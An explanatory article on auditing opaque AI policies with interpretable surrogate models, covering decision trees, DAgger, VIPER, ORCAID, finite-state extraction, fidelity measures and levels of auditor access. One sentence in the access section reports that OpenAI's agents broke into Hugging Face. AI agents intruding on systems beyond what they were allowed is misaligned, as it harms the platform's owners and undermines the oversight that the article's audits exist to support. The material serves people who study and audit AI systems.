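# Auditing opaque AI policies before deployment with interpretable surrogate models

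## What is a surrogate model of a policy, and why would an auditor build one?

In machine learning, a policy is the rule that determines what a system does given what it observes. A surrogate model of a policy is a second, simpler model, such as a handful of if-then rules, fitted to the policy's outputs to show roughly how the policy behaves. Many policies are neural networks, which encode their rule in thousands or billions of numbers, and nobody can read the rule from those numbers. An auditor who must judge such a policy before deployment can send it inputs, record the outputs, fit a surrogate to these records and study the surrogate instead. The findings apply to the policy only where the surrogate agrees with it, and most of the method's problems come from this condition.

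### Policies, states, actions and rewards

A policy, written π: S → A, maps every state in a set S to an action in a set A. For a thermostat, the state is the room's temperature and the actions are "heater on" and "heater off". Its policy might be to turn the heater on below 19 degrees and off otherwise. A neural network controller also maps states to actions, but with more inputs. In cart-pole, a common exercise in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright, the state is four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and velocity) and the action is a push to the left or right. For a language model agent, which carries out tasks by issuing commands, the state is all the text it has received so far, from the user's instruction to the output of its last command, and the action is the next command or message. Language models usually choose actions at random, with probabilities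 that depend on the state, so their policies are written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes how such policies are usually produced by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and issues a reward, a number that scores the step. The aim is the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards still to come. Designers often shrink later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ….

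A policy's actions help determine which state it encounters next, whereas an image classifier's outputs don't affect which image it receives next. A policy's state distribution is how often each state occurs while the policy runs. Two policies that disagree on a few actions can end up with quite different state distributions.

### Opacity, access and audits

Reading a network's weights doesn't explain its decisions, because no single weight corresponds to anything a person would recognise as a reason to brake or to push left. This opacity remains even when the owner gives an auditor full access, and auditors often get much less than that.

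*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access an auditor can have. Black-box access lets the auditor submit inputs of their choice and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities from which it samples its answer. White-box access gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights and its activations (the values inside the network while it processes an input), and lets them train it further. Outside-the-box access provides background material on the model, including its training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

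Surrogate extraction, the procedure that produces a surrogate from the policy's answers, can work with query access alone: inputs in, outputs out. That is its main practical attraction. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the case for it as the minimum that any audit needs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats it as possibly adequate for minor updates and low-risk models, and recommends grey-box access for releases with a large jump in capability. Even queries are not a given. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, the only outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model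 involved, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

Goyal and colleagues also measured how much deeper access helps. They trained small auditing networks to examine populations of toy classifiers, and varied the number of queries, the size of the auditing network and the depth of access. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Outputs are enough for this task because the gap is calculated from them. Another task was to detect a developer who reports the model's answer to a different input from the one queried. With predictions alone, the auditing networks did no better than chance. Query access suits a surrogate well because a surrogate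 describes which outputs go with which inputs, but an auditor who builds one this way has to assume that the answers come from the policy.

The terms "audit" and "assurance" have no settled definitions. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party of whether an organisation's claims are accurate or its systems meet a standard. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses assurance as the broader term for measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, whether the developer or an outsider does the work. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, emphasises independence and prefers to call a product team's check of its own system "assurance" rather than an audit. Surrogates can be used in either, and their findings may also be included in a safety case, which is a structured,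 evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### A braking policy and its surrogate

Suppose a small neural network decides when a car brakes for an obstacle ahead. Its state is two numbers, the distance to the obstacle in metres and the car's speed in metres per second, and its actions are "brake" and "coast". The auditor has query access. They draw 10,000 states evenly from distances of 0 to 100 metres and speeds of 0 to 40 metres per second, record the network's action in each, and fit a decision tree with four end points:

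- Distance under 15 m: brake.
- Distance from 15 m to 60 m, speed 14 m/s or more: brake.
- Distance from 15 m to 60 m, speed under 14 m/s: coast.
- Distance over 60 m: coast.

The last rule leaves out speed. If hard braking on a dry road slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, a car at speed v needs v²/16 metres to stop. Sixty metres is enough up to about 31 m/s, or 110 km/h. A car travelling at 40 m/s needs 100 metres, and if it starts to brake at 60 it hits the obstacle at about 25 m/s. Test drives in town would have missed this, however many the auditor ran. The tree gives the auditor a specific suspicion, which one query to the network, at 80 metres and 40 m/s, can confirm. If the network coasts, the finding no longer depends on the tree.

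The same tree could hide a dangerous error. Suppose the network also coasts in a small pocket of states where it should brake, at distances of 20 to 30 metres and speeds of 18 to 19 m/s. The pocket covers 0.25 percent of the sampled range, so about 25 of the 10,000 samples fall inside it. With only four end points, the tree has no separate branch for these samples. It predicts "brake" there and can still agree with the network on 99.75 percent of the samples. Ordinary driving does not expose the error either, because a car that approaches an obstacle at less than 100 km/h starts braking at 60 metres and is too slow to enter the pocket by the time it gets close enough. But if a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car doing 18.5 m/s, the car coasts for ten metres before it brakes, and the remaining 20 metres are over a metre too short for it to stop.

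A tree is only one of the forms that people can read. The braking policy could equally go into any of these:

| Form | The braking policy in that form |
|---|---|
| Rule list | Ordered rules, of which the first that applies decides: under 15 m, brake; otherwise over 60 m, coast; otherwise at 14 m/s or more, brake; otherwise coast |
| Linear model | One weighted sum with a threshold: brake when 4 × speed is greater than distance |
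| Additive model | One curve gives points for distance, another gives points for speed; brake when the total is above zero |
| Program | Short code with arithmetic and conditions: brake if speed² / 16 + 5 is greater than distance |
| State machine | A few modes and the conditions for switching: go from "cruise" to "brake" when the obstacle is close, stay in "brake" until the car stands still |

These surrogates can represent different kinds of behaviour. The linear model cannot express a limit at 60 metres that holds at every speed, so it would have hidden the flaw that the tree revealed. The state machine has a memory, which an auditor needs when the policy's action depends on what happened earlier. Trees are the most common choice in the literature. Saulières counted 34 works on surrogates of policies, and 17 of them use trees.

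All of these are global surrogates if the auditor fits them over the policy's whole range of inputs. A local surrogate imitates the policy only near a single input, so it explains only why the policy chose its action there. Near 58 metres and 20 m/s, a local surrogate of the braking network would put all its weight on distance, because a few more metres would change the action and a small change in speed would not. Near 40 metres and 14 m/s, a local surrogate would put all its weight on speed. Each is correct near its own input but doesn't describe the policy as a whole.

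### Where the method comes from

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree to imitate a trained network. Ordinary tree-growing methods have few training examples left for choosing splits near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN generates new examples that satisfy all the conditions higher on the branch and uses the network to label them, so that it has at least 1,000 examples before choosing each split. It first expands the node that accounts for the largest share of inputs on which the tree and the network still disagree. On four data sets (heart disease, votes in Congress and two tasks on DNA), trees of at most 15 internal nodes gave the same answer as their networks on 85.7 to 95.9 percent of test examples. Craven and Shavlik called this percentage fidelity, and the term is still used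 for how closely a surrogate matches the original model.

In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) applied the approach to control policies. Like an auditor, they aimed to find faults by examining the tree before deploying the original model. To test whether the method could find a flaw they had planted, they trained a model to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months and included the time until recurrence among its inputs, which reveals the answer. That input appeared in all ten of the small trees they extracted, and at the top of six.

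The cart-pole example from Bastani and colleagues is closer to an audit of a policy. Their seven-node tree reduced to one rule: push right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071. The rule treats left and right differently, although the task is symmetric. After watching an animation of the simulation, they traced this asymmetry to the cart starting off to the left, which gave the policy little experience of moving right. The tree earned a reward of 152.3 when it ran the cart itself, against 200 for the policy. It therefore left out a fair amount of the policy's behavior, but it still revealed the asymmetry that they went on to investigate.

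*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports a blinded test in which a language model built surrogates of medical prediction models, some of which had planted flaws. The language model used only queries to build the surrogates and took a median of 16 minutes per run.

### Other routes, and two uses of a surrogate

An auditor could instead test the policy directly. Testing yields facts about the policy itself rather than a second model, but only at the inputs somebody thought to try, and Casper and colleagues point out that black-box tests have proved unreliable for failures outside typical test sets. They say the same of explanations produced by black-box methods, and that warning applies to surrogates. The tree misses the pocket in the braking network for the same reason the test drives do. Direct verification, a mathematical proof that the network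 never does something forbidden, would catch the pocket, but it requires the weights, a precise statement of what is forbidden, and computation that grows quickly with the size of the network. The developer could also train a readable policy from the start, as 54 of the works in Saulières's survey do, but an auditor seldom has that choice because the policy already exists when the audit begins.

The developer could also extract a surrogate, find that it drives well, and put it into the car in place of the network. This is a legitimate use of surrogates, but it is different from auditing. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) first distinguished extracting rules *using* neural networks from extracting rules *for* them. Whether a surrogate should copy the network's mistakes or correct them depends on its purpose. An audit needs a surrogate that copies them, so one that performs better than the network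 is a bad surrogate for an audit. For example, the braking network mistakenly coasts at 80 metres and 40 m/s. A surrogate that will replace the network should brake there, but one used as evidence about the network should coast, because braking would hide the mistake from the auditor.

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, extended the argument to policies, where it applies more strongly. Each of a classifier's answers can be marked right or wrong, but a policy earns its return over a whole run, and two policies can earn the same return by behaving entirely differently. Equal performance is therefore no evidence that a surrogate resembles the policy, and a surrogate that closely resembles the policy may still perform differently. Bewley cites an experiment on car-driving policies in which the largest trees reproduced over 99.9 percent of actions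 on unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Bewley advises choosing one purpose for the surrogate and judging it by that alone. An auditor builds the surrogate to analyse the policy and should not deploy it in the policy's place.

That last piece of advice may be too strict. In the cart-pole study by Bastani and colleagues, a larger tree from their method matched the policy's action in 86.8 percent of test states and earned a reward of 190. A tree from a standard method matched it in 83.8 percent of states but earned only 35.6. The two trees look almost equally good if judged by agreement alone. Running them reveals that the standard tree chooses wrong actions in critical states, where a mistake loses much of the reward still to come. An auditor would want to know that before drawing conclusions about the policy from the tree.

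## How is a readable surrogate extracted from a neural network policy?

The braking network has only two inputs, so 10,000 evenly spread queries cover its range well. Even coverage becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Half-cheetah, a standard simulated task in which a two-legged body learns to run, has 17 inputs. A grid with ten values per input would have 10¹⁷ points, nearly all of them postures and speeds that never occur in a run. Extraction methods therefore run a policy in a simulator, record the states it passes through and fit the surrogate to those states. The resulting surrogate depends heavily on which policy is run.

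### Plain imitation, and why it drifts

The obvious way to collect training data is to run the audited policy itself. The auditor records each state with the action the policy takes there, then fits a tree to these pairs as with any classifier. This is the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a learner (here, the tree) copies an expert (the audited policy) from examples.

A decision tree trained on a policy's recorded actions can agree with the policy in almost every recorded state and still go wrong when it runs by itself. Its first wrong action takes it slightly off the recorded paths, where it has fewer training examples, so another error is more likely. An auditor who uses the tree to predict whole runs will then see runs that the policy would not produce.

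Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose a run has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the surrogate π̂ disagrees with the audited policy π in a fraction ε of the states that π visits. Over a whole run, the chances of a first disagreement add up to at most Tε. In the worst case the surrogate never recovers and pays the full cost at every remaining step, which is at most T. If J is the expected total cost of a run, then

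J(π̂) ≤ J(π) + T²ε.

With 100 steps and a disagreement rate of one in a thousand, errors that did not compound would add an average loss of 0.1 per run, whereas the bound allows 10. The bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the extra loss grows with the square of T.

More recordings of the expert do not help much, as Ross and colleagues found with a racing game. A person drove a kart around a floating track, and a simple controller learned from the recordings to steer using the game's images. Extra laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all alike and hardly ever showed how to recover from a mistake. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The learner kept getting stuck right up against obstacles, where the expert had never been in the recordings.

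Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects states by running the learner, but still takes the correct actions from the expert:

1. Run the expert, record its states and actions, and fit a first surrogate.
2. Run the surrogate and record the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and fit a new surrogate to the whole collection.
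5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the surrogate that does best on fresh data.

In the racing game, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds, each consisting of one lap of about 1,000 states. In *Mario*, the learner got stuck, received the right action for that position, and learned to get out. A human expert would soon tire of labelling thousands of odd situations, but an audited network can label as many states as the auditor can run through it. DAgger requires a simulator and the freedom to query the network on any state. If the developer provides only a file of logged runs, the auditor is limited to plain imitation.

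The guarantee for DAgger is J(π̂) ≤ J(π) + uTε_N, plus a constant that does not grow with T. Here ε_N is the error of the best available surrogate on the states collected over N rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a car that strays half a metre can steer back, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong push makes a pole fall, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. DAgger also can't make up for a surrogate that is too simple. If no tree with four end points comes close to the policy, ε_N stays large however many rounds the auditor runs.

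DAgger may add states that the deployed policy never visits, because the surrogate's mistakes can lead to them. These states help an auditor see how the policy responds off its usual path. But the surrogate's errors determine which of them are added, so an auditor who worries about ice or a failing sensor has to add those states on purpose.

### VIPER: more weight for the states that matter

DAgger treats all disagreements between the surrogate and the network alike, although most are harmless and a few end the run. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) changed this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* with VIPER, an algorithm that later extraction work still uses as a baseline. They meant the tree to run in place of the network, and wanted it small enough for mathematical proofs of safety.

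VIPER relies on Q-values. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the audited policy from then on, and V(s) is the expected return from following the policy straight away, so V(s) = Q(s, π(s)). The weight of a state is

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

which is the return lost by taking the worst possible action there. Suppose a cart-pole run has 100 steps left, each worth one point. With the pole upright and still, a push either way can be corrected, both Q-values are 100 and the weight is 0. With the pole leaning far to the right, a push to the right saves the run (100 points) and a push to the left loses it after three more steps (3 points), so the weight is 97. This second state is a critical state, and VIPER makes sure that the tree gets it right.

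The algorithm adds this weight to DAgger's loop:

1. Record a number of runs, with the network in control in the first round and the latest tree in every later round.
2. Label every state in these runs with the network's action and add it to the collected data.
3. Draw a new training set from the collection, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a decision tree to the new set with CART, a standard method that repeatedly splits the data at a threshold on one input, so that each side is as uniform as possible in its actions.
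5. After the last round, test all the trees on held-out data and return the best.

Resampling in step 3 lets VIPER use an ordinary tree-fitting program unchanged, because a state with twice the weight appears about twice as often in the resampled data.

Computing the weights requires more than query access. Deep Q-networks, a common type, choose actions by calculating Q-values, which an auditor with grey-box access can read. For networks that output action probabilities instead, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability as the Q-value. A state then counts as critical when the network assigns almost no probability to one of the actions, which measures the network's confidence and only indirectly the danger. An auditor who sees only the chosen action has to fall back on DAgger.

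The performance bound for this kind of weighting is

J(π̂) ≤ J(π) + Tε_N,

again plus a term that grows at most slowly. It holds with high probability once the number of rounds is large enough, and the factor u has gone. The proof rests on an exact identity. At each step of the surrogate's run, take the return that its action would lose if the network took over immediately afterwards. Added up over the run, these losses equal the whole difference in expected cost between surrogate and network. No single loss can exceed the weight of its state, so a surrogate that errs only in states of low weight can't fall far behind.

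Part of the factor remains, because ε_N now multiplies each error by the weight of its state. If the surrogate errs in 1 percent of the steps in a 200-step run, always in states where an error loses at most half a point, the new bound allows a loss of 200 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1 point. If the same task also has states in which an error could lose all 200 points, DAgger's bound is 200 × 200 × 0.01 = 400 points, twice the maximum possible loss, even though the surrogate never errs in those states. Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which the policy that agrees with the expert more often earns far less reward.

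The bound applies to a more general algorithm that Bastani and colleagues call Q-DAgger. VIPER is a practical adaptation of it and has no guarantee of its own, because the proof requires a convex loss function (bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is also the lowest point overall), and decision trees don't have one.

The experiments still show a large gain. On Atari Pong, where a perfect score is 21, they looked for the smallest tree that reached a given score:

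| Score in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

For cart-pole, a tree with three nodes (one question and two answers) earned the full reward. The half-cheetah tree earned a reward of 4,014, or 96 percent of the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to read in full.

These figures measure how well the trees play, which is what matters if a tree will replace the network. In an audit, though, the weighting can hide the network's mistakes. Suppose the Q-values are exact and the braking network coasts where it should brake. With only two actions, the wrong action is also the worst one, so V(s) equals the minimum Q-value and the weight is zero. VIPER would then drop those states from the training set, and the tree's output there would depend on what the network does in nearby states. In practice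 the Q-values are usually the network's own estimates, so the weight is not zero, but it comes from the same faulty estimates that produced the mistake. An auditor can guard against this by fitting part of the data without weights and by choosing the final tree for its agreement with the network rather than its reward.

### ORCAID: slanted splits and formulas in the leaves

A CART tree fails on Half-cheetah for two reasons. First, each split tests a single input, so the tree can follow a slanted boundary only in many small steps. Second, the network's actions are continuous forces on six joints, but each leaf holds one fixed value, so the tree also needs many small steps to approximate a smoothly changing force. In *ORCAID* (July 2026), Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues present a method that addresses both problems.

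ORCAID first runs the network and records the states it visits. A policy spends much of its time in a few regions, such as near the starting position, and these would dominate a surrogate fitted directly to the recorded states. The method therefore groups the states into clusters, picks cluster centres at random with equal probability, adds a little random noise to each pick, and computes the network's action at the resulting point. For Lunar Lander, a task in which a spacecraft must land gently, 50,000 recorded steps became 30 clusters and then 5,000 noisy samples. The noise spreads the samples into the area around the usual paths, where a surrogate that drifts is likely to end up. However, some of the samples are physically impossible. For example, the length of a pendulum's arm constrains its height and sideways position together, and adding noise to each separately violates that constraint.

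The tree-building step then searches for oblique splits, which compare a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold. There are infinitely many of these, so ORCAID starts by drawing random planes through the data points and refines the best one if it is not good enough. It scores each split by how well one linear formula on each side reproduces the network's actions. Each leaf keeps a linear formula for every action, and ORCAID removes inputs that contribute almost nothing. Finally, it merges neighbouring regions where one formula does nearly as well as two, and rewrites the result as if-then rules. The whole procedure runs inside a DAgger loop, which adds new states only where the surrogate and the network differ widely.

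One of the models that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues print in full is for a pendulum that a motor must swing up and balance. Let x be the height of the free end, y its sideways position and v its speed of rotation, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The model uses three conditions:

- A: 0.24y + 0.97v ≥ 0.60
- B: 0.19x + 0.41y + 0.89v ≥ 0.87
- C: 0.39y + 0.87v − 0.30x ≥ 0.33

| When it applies | Torque |
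|---|---|
| A and B | 6.07 − 4.94x − 4.66y |
| A but not B | 3.47 − 1.11x − 1.04y − 1.41v |
| C but not A | 2.54x − 1.05y − 1.55 |
| Neither A nor C | 2.74x + 3.20y − 2.80 |

A reader can work out what this surrogate does. When the pendulum swings through its lowest point, x is 0 and y is 0.5. If it is moving fast in the positive direction, say with v = 0.8, then A and B hold and the torque is 3.74. If it is moving fast in the negative direction, say with v = 0.2, only C holds and the torque is −2.08. In both cases, the motor pushes the pendulum in the direction it is already moving. The ordinary decision tree for the same network is more than 200 lines long.

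The main experiments cover nine control tasks, and each figure is an average over nine runs. The comparison methods include ordinary decision trees trained in a DAgger loop, which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues regard as VIPER without the Q-values. They also include Cubist, an older method whose rules test one input at a time but end in linear formulas. Each table cell gives the surrogate's reward as a percentage of the network's, then the mean squared error of the surrogate's actions in thousandths, then the surrogate's size.

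| Task | ORCAID | Decision tree | Cubist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98 / 17 / 24 | 99 / 20 / 185 | 97 / 22 / 49 |
| Pendulum | 92 / 24 / 59 | 93 / 37 / 1,625 | 95 / 21 / 250 |
| Lunar Lander | 90 / 71 / 316 | 39 / 102 / 4,099 | 88 / 64 / 1,161 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84 / 15 / 19 | 85 / 7 / 848 | 82 / 8 / 27 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103 / 12 / 146 | 5 / 42 / 4,147 | 69 / 12 / 1,595 |
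| Reacher | 80 / 3 / 457 | 56 / 7 / 3,328 | 81 / 2 / 4,820 |
| Swimmer | 90 / 59 / 62 | 95 / 58 / 2,384 | 101 / 36 / 2,761 |
| Hopper | 89 / 51 / 720 | 17 / 56 / 4,238 | 86 / 46 / 850 |
| Half-cheetah | 78 / 51 / 3,215 | 47 / 72 / 6,032 | 85 / 42 / 7,500 |

Size here is the number of coefficients and conditions in a model, so it is not comparable with VIPER's node counts. ORCAID's models are the smallest of the three on every task, and on Swimmer its model is less than a fortieth the size of Cubist's. But Cubist has lower error than ORCAID on seven of the nine tasks and ties on another, which casts doubt on the claim that ORCAID also represents the network more accurately. An auditor who cares most about a close match and can accept a longer model would often do better with Cubist. On half-cheetah, none of the methods produces a model that a person could understand.

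The Hopper row shows the effect of drift. The ordinary tree's error is only slightly higher than ORCAID's (56 against 51), but it earns 17 percent of the network's reward, while ORCAID earns 89 percent.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter by removing them one at a time. On Swimmer, with trees of depth two, the full method reached 90 percent of the network's reward. It reached 72 percent without the DAgger loop, 70 percent with 5 clusters instead of 100, and 83 percent with fixed values in the leaves instead of formulas. Leaving out the merging step hardly changed the reward but increased the size from 62 to 78. On Pendulum, a simpler task, the DAgger loop made no difference, so its value depends on how easily small errors reduce the reward in a given task.

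Some of the design choices suit replacing the network better than auditing it. The DAgger loop stops as soon as a new round lowers the surrogate's reward, even if the new surrogate resembles the network more closely. The evidence for readability is also weak. Six language models compared the surrogates and mostly preferred ORCAID's, but no people took part.

### Policies with memory

All the surrogates so far choose an action from the current input alone, but many networks also have memory. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers that it updates at every step, and its action depends on this list, so the same input can lead to different actions at different times. The training examples for a tree fitted to inputs and actions would then contradict each other, and the tree would average them.

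The natural surrogate for such a policy is a state machine like the one for the braking policy. Each mode has a fixed action, and a table gives the next mode for every combination of current mode and input. Computer scientists call this a Moore machine, or an automaton if the only outputs are "accept" and "reject".

An auditor can extract a surrogate using queries alone. Suppose a recurrent network reads strings of 0s and 1s, and accepts a string unless it contains three 0s in a row. An auditor who doesn't know this rule tries a few short strings, finds that the network accepts them all, and guesses an automaton with a single mode that accepts everything. The auditor then tests the guess on more strings until they find a counterexample, 000, which the network rejects.

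This counterexample shows that the network must remember something, and the auditor can find out what by stopping at each point along it and trying different continuations:

| Read so far | Then nothing | Then 0 | Then 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | accept | accept | accept |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject |

All four rows differ, so the automaton needs at least four modes. A few more queries give the transitions. After 1, 01 or 001, the network responds to every continuation in the table as it did at the start, so a 1 leads from any of the first three modes back to the first. After 0001 it still rejects everything, so the automaton can't leave the fourth mode. The new automaton counts the 0s since the last 1 and rejects permanently once it reaches three, and no further test contradicts it.

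Learning algorithms of this kind use two types of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a given string, which can be found by running the network. An equivalence query checks whether the guessed automaton matches the network on every possible string, and returns a counterexample if it does not. Weiss and others applied this approach to recurrent networks in 2018. An auditor with only query access can only approximate the equivalence query by trying many strings. That works well for finding a short counterexample such as 000, but if only one particular sequence of 20 binary symbols triggered a flaw, a random string of that length would hit it about once in a million tries.

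In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) extract a surrogate from the network's internals, extending this approach from networks that accept strings to policies that choose actions. They train a small extra network that compresses the policy's memory through a bottleneck, a row of units that can only take the values −1, 0 and 1, and then reconstructs the original numbers as closely as it can. A second bottleneck does the same for the processed input. With both inserted into the policy, every memory becomes one of a limited number of codes. If performance suffers, they retrain the modified network to match the original's action probabilities. They then run it, record every transition that occurs between memory codes, and merge codes that behave identically. The method requires white-box access.

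One of their tests used the same three-zeros rule. The machine had 17 or 18 modes before merging, depending on the size of the bottleneck, and the correct four afterwards. With another rule, which accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, the larger bottleneck again gave the correct four modes, but the smaller one gave 115 modes and an accuracy of 96 percent. A machine can therefore have many modes because of the extraction settings rather than the policy.

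Koul and colleagues then applied their method to six Atari games. Their smallest machine for Pong had 3 modes and 10 input symbols, down from 373 and 372 before merging, and still won with the perfect score of 21. In this machine the input alone determines the next mode, so they concluded that the policy does not use its memory. The machines for Bowling and Freeway had a single input symbol, so they ignore the screen and play a fixed sequence of moves. The Freeway machine presses "up" at every step.

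The machines did less well on Breakout, where the best scored 423 and the network scored 773. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue, and the machine never did. This moment is rare in the recorded runs, so the bottlenecks had not learned to reconstruct it well, even though all later play depends on it. VIPER's weights address the same problem for trees, but Koul's method has no equivalent.

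*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020), a later study of the same kind of machine, came to a different view of Pong. It argues that merging modes makes a machine smaller but harder to understand, because it combines situations that a person would keep apart. The study keeps the large machine and simplifies only its diagram, for instance by drawing a long, unbranched chain of modes as a single arrow. The simplified diagram shows the decision points, where the next mode depends on the input. The Pong machine had one decision point, reached once per round, where it entered one of three loops. The frames that led to different loops were almost identical, and the machine was branching on a very slight difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds.

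To find out whether such a branch matters, Danesh and colleagues remove it, make the machine always take the most common path, and check the score. In all seven Atari games, they could remove every branch without losing points, so a fixed sequence of moves plays as well as the network. In cart-pole and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed arm, two decision points remained and made sense. In cart-pole, for example, the machine switches from pushing left to pushing right when the pole's velocity passes a threshold.

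One machine for Pong suggests that the policy reacts to the screen and needs no memory, while another suggests that it can play without the screen. Both earn 21 points. The games in these experiments were deterministic, so the same moves always produce the same frames, and it is hard to tell whether a player is reacting to the screen or repeating a fixed sequence of moves. To find out, an auditor has to disturb the game, for example by moving the ball, and watch the original network. The pruned machine can't show which it is, because pruning deliberately changes the policy. It shows that the branches were unnecessary for the score, but the original network still takes them.

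The approach is less useful when the environment involves chance. For Lunar Lander, pruning left 184 of 195 decision points in one machine and 230 of 249 in another. In Atari games with added randomness, different runs passed through mostly different modes, so the machine was close to a list of everything that had happened. Danesh and colleagues leave open whether their method falls short there or whether the networks really store many separate routines.

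### When the inputs are pixels

People can't make sense of a rule about a single pixel, even if the surrogate has a simple form. The kart controller of Ross and colleagues is a weighted sum, but its inputs are the colour values of a 25 by 19 pixel image, so it has 1,425 weights. For policies that take images as input, the auditor needs a second description of the state in terms that people use.

Bastani and colleagues wrote such a description by hand. Their Pong network takes the screen image as input, while the tree takes the position and velocity of the ball and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the paddle, all calculated from that image. At every step, the network's action becomes the label for the tree's inputs. This works as long as somebody can write a program that finds the relevant objects, which is easy for Pong and much harder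 for a street scene.

The choice of quantities also limits what the audit can find. If the network reacts to the score display at the top of the screen, a tree that uses only ball and paddle values can't show it. Two frames with the same ball and paddle values but different actions reveal such a gap, because they must differ in something the chosen quantities leave out. An auditor can search the recorded data for such pairs or produce them by editing the rest of the image. If the policy has a memory, the two frames may differ only in what came before them.

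The bottlenecks of Koul and colleagues avoid the manual work by turning each frame into a symbol automatically, but in the Atari study nobody had yet worked out what the symbols meant. Danesh and colleagues try to supply the meaning with attention maps, which compare two frames that lead to different branches and highlight the pixels most responsible for the difference. In Pong, one branch depended on whether the round was odd or even, and they had removed it without losing a point. Yet its attention map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which would lead anyone who knows the game to conclude that the policy was tracking the ball in order to hit it.

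## How is the match between surrogate and policy measured, and how close is close enough?

The simplest measure of match is agreement. The auditor picks a set D of n inputs, runs the audited policy π and the surrogate π̂ on each of them, and calculates

fidelity on D = (number of inputs in D where π̂(s) = π(s)) / n.

The result depends on D as much as on the two models. The braking tree scored 99.75 percent on evenly spread states. The same tree would score 100 percent on states recorded in ordinary driving and zero on states from the pocket it misses.

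Bewley lists three candidates for D: the states that the policy visits, the states that the surrogate visits when it runs alone, and states chosen for a particular question. The first is the natural default for an audit. *RevengeBench* (2026), a benchmark for reconstructing game-playing programs from their behaviour, also takes its test states from the target program's games. If they came from the reconstruction's games, the reconstruction could score well by steering into states where the right action is easy to guess.

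If a policy samples its actions from a probability distribution, auditors also have to decide how to weight the states in which they compare it with the surrogate. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) rewrites neural network policies as rules in the programming language Prolog and reports two rates at which the rules disagree with the network's most likely action. The first weights states by how often the network visits them when it samples its actions, and the second by how often it would visit them if it always took its most likely action.

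A high score can also mean very little when the policy takes the same action most of the time. If a car coasts in 97 percent of recorded moments, a surrogate that always coasts has a fidelity of 97 percent. Measuring fidelity separately for each action reveals the problem, because the surrogate scores 100 percent where the network coasts and zero where it brakes.

### Actions that are numbers

Two models that output a force or a steering angle almost never agree exactly, so the auditor has to measure how far apart they are. The mean squared error is the average of (π̂(s) − π(s))² over D. It depends on the units of the action, and many studies therefore report

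R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the policy's actions on D).

An R² of 1 means the surrogate matches the policy perfectly, and a surrogate that always outputs the policy's average action scores 0. *RevengeBench* uses graded distances for quantities such as the size of a poker raise, but scores the direction a snake turns as either a match or a mismatch, because "almost right" has no clear meaning there.

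An average error doesn't show the order in which errors occur. In the student project *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) fitted a tree of at most seven levels to a network that balances a pole. Both kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test runs. But the network applies a smoothly varying force, while the tree keeps switching abruptly between directions. An auditor who used the tree to judge wear on the motor would get the wrong answer, even though the tree and the network earned the same reward.

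### When agreement and reward point in opposite directions

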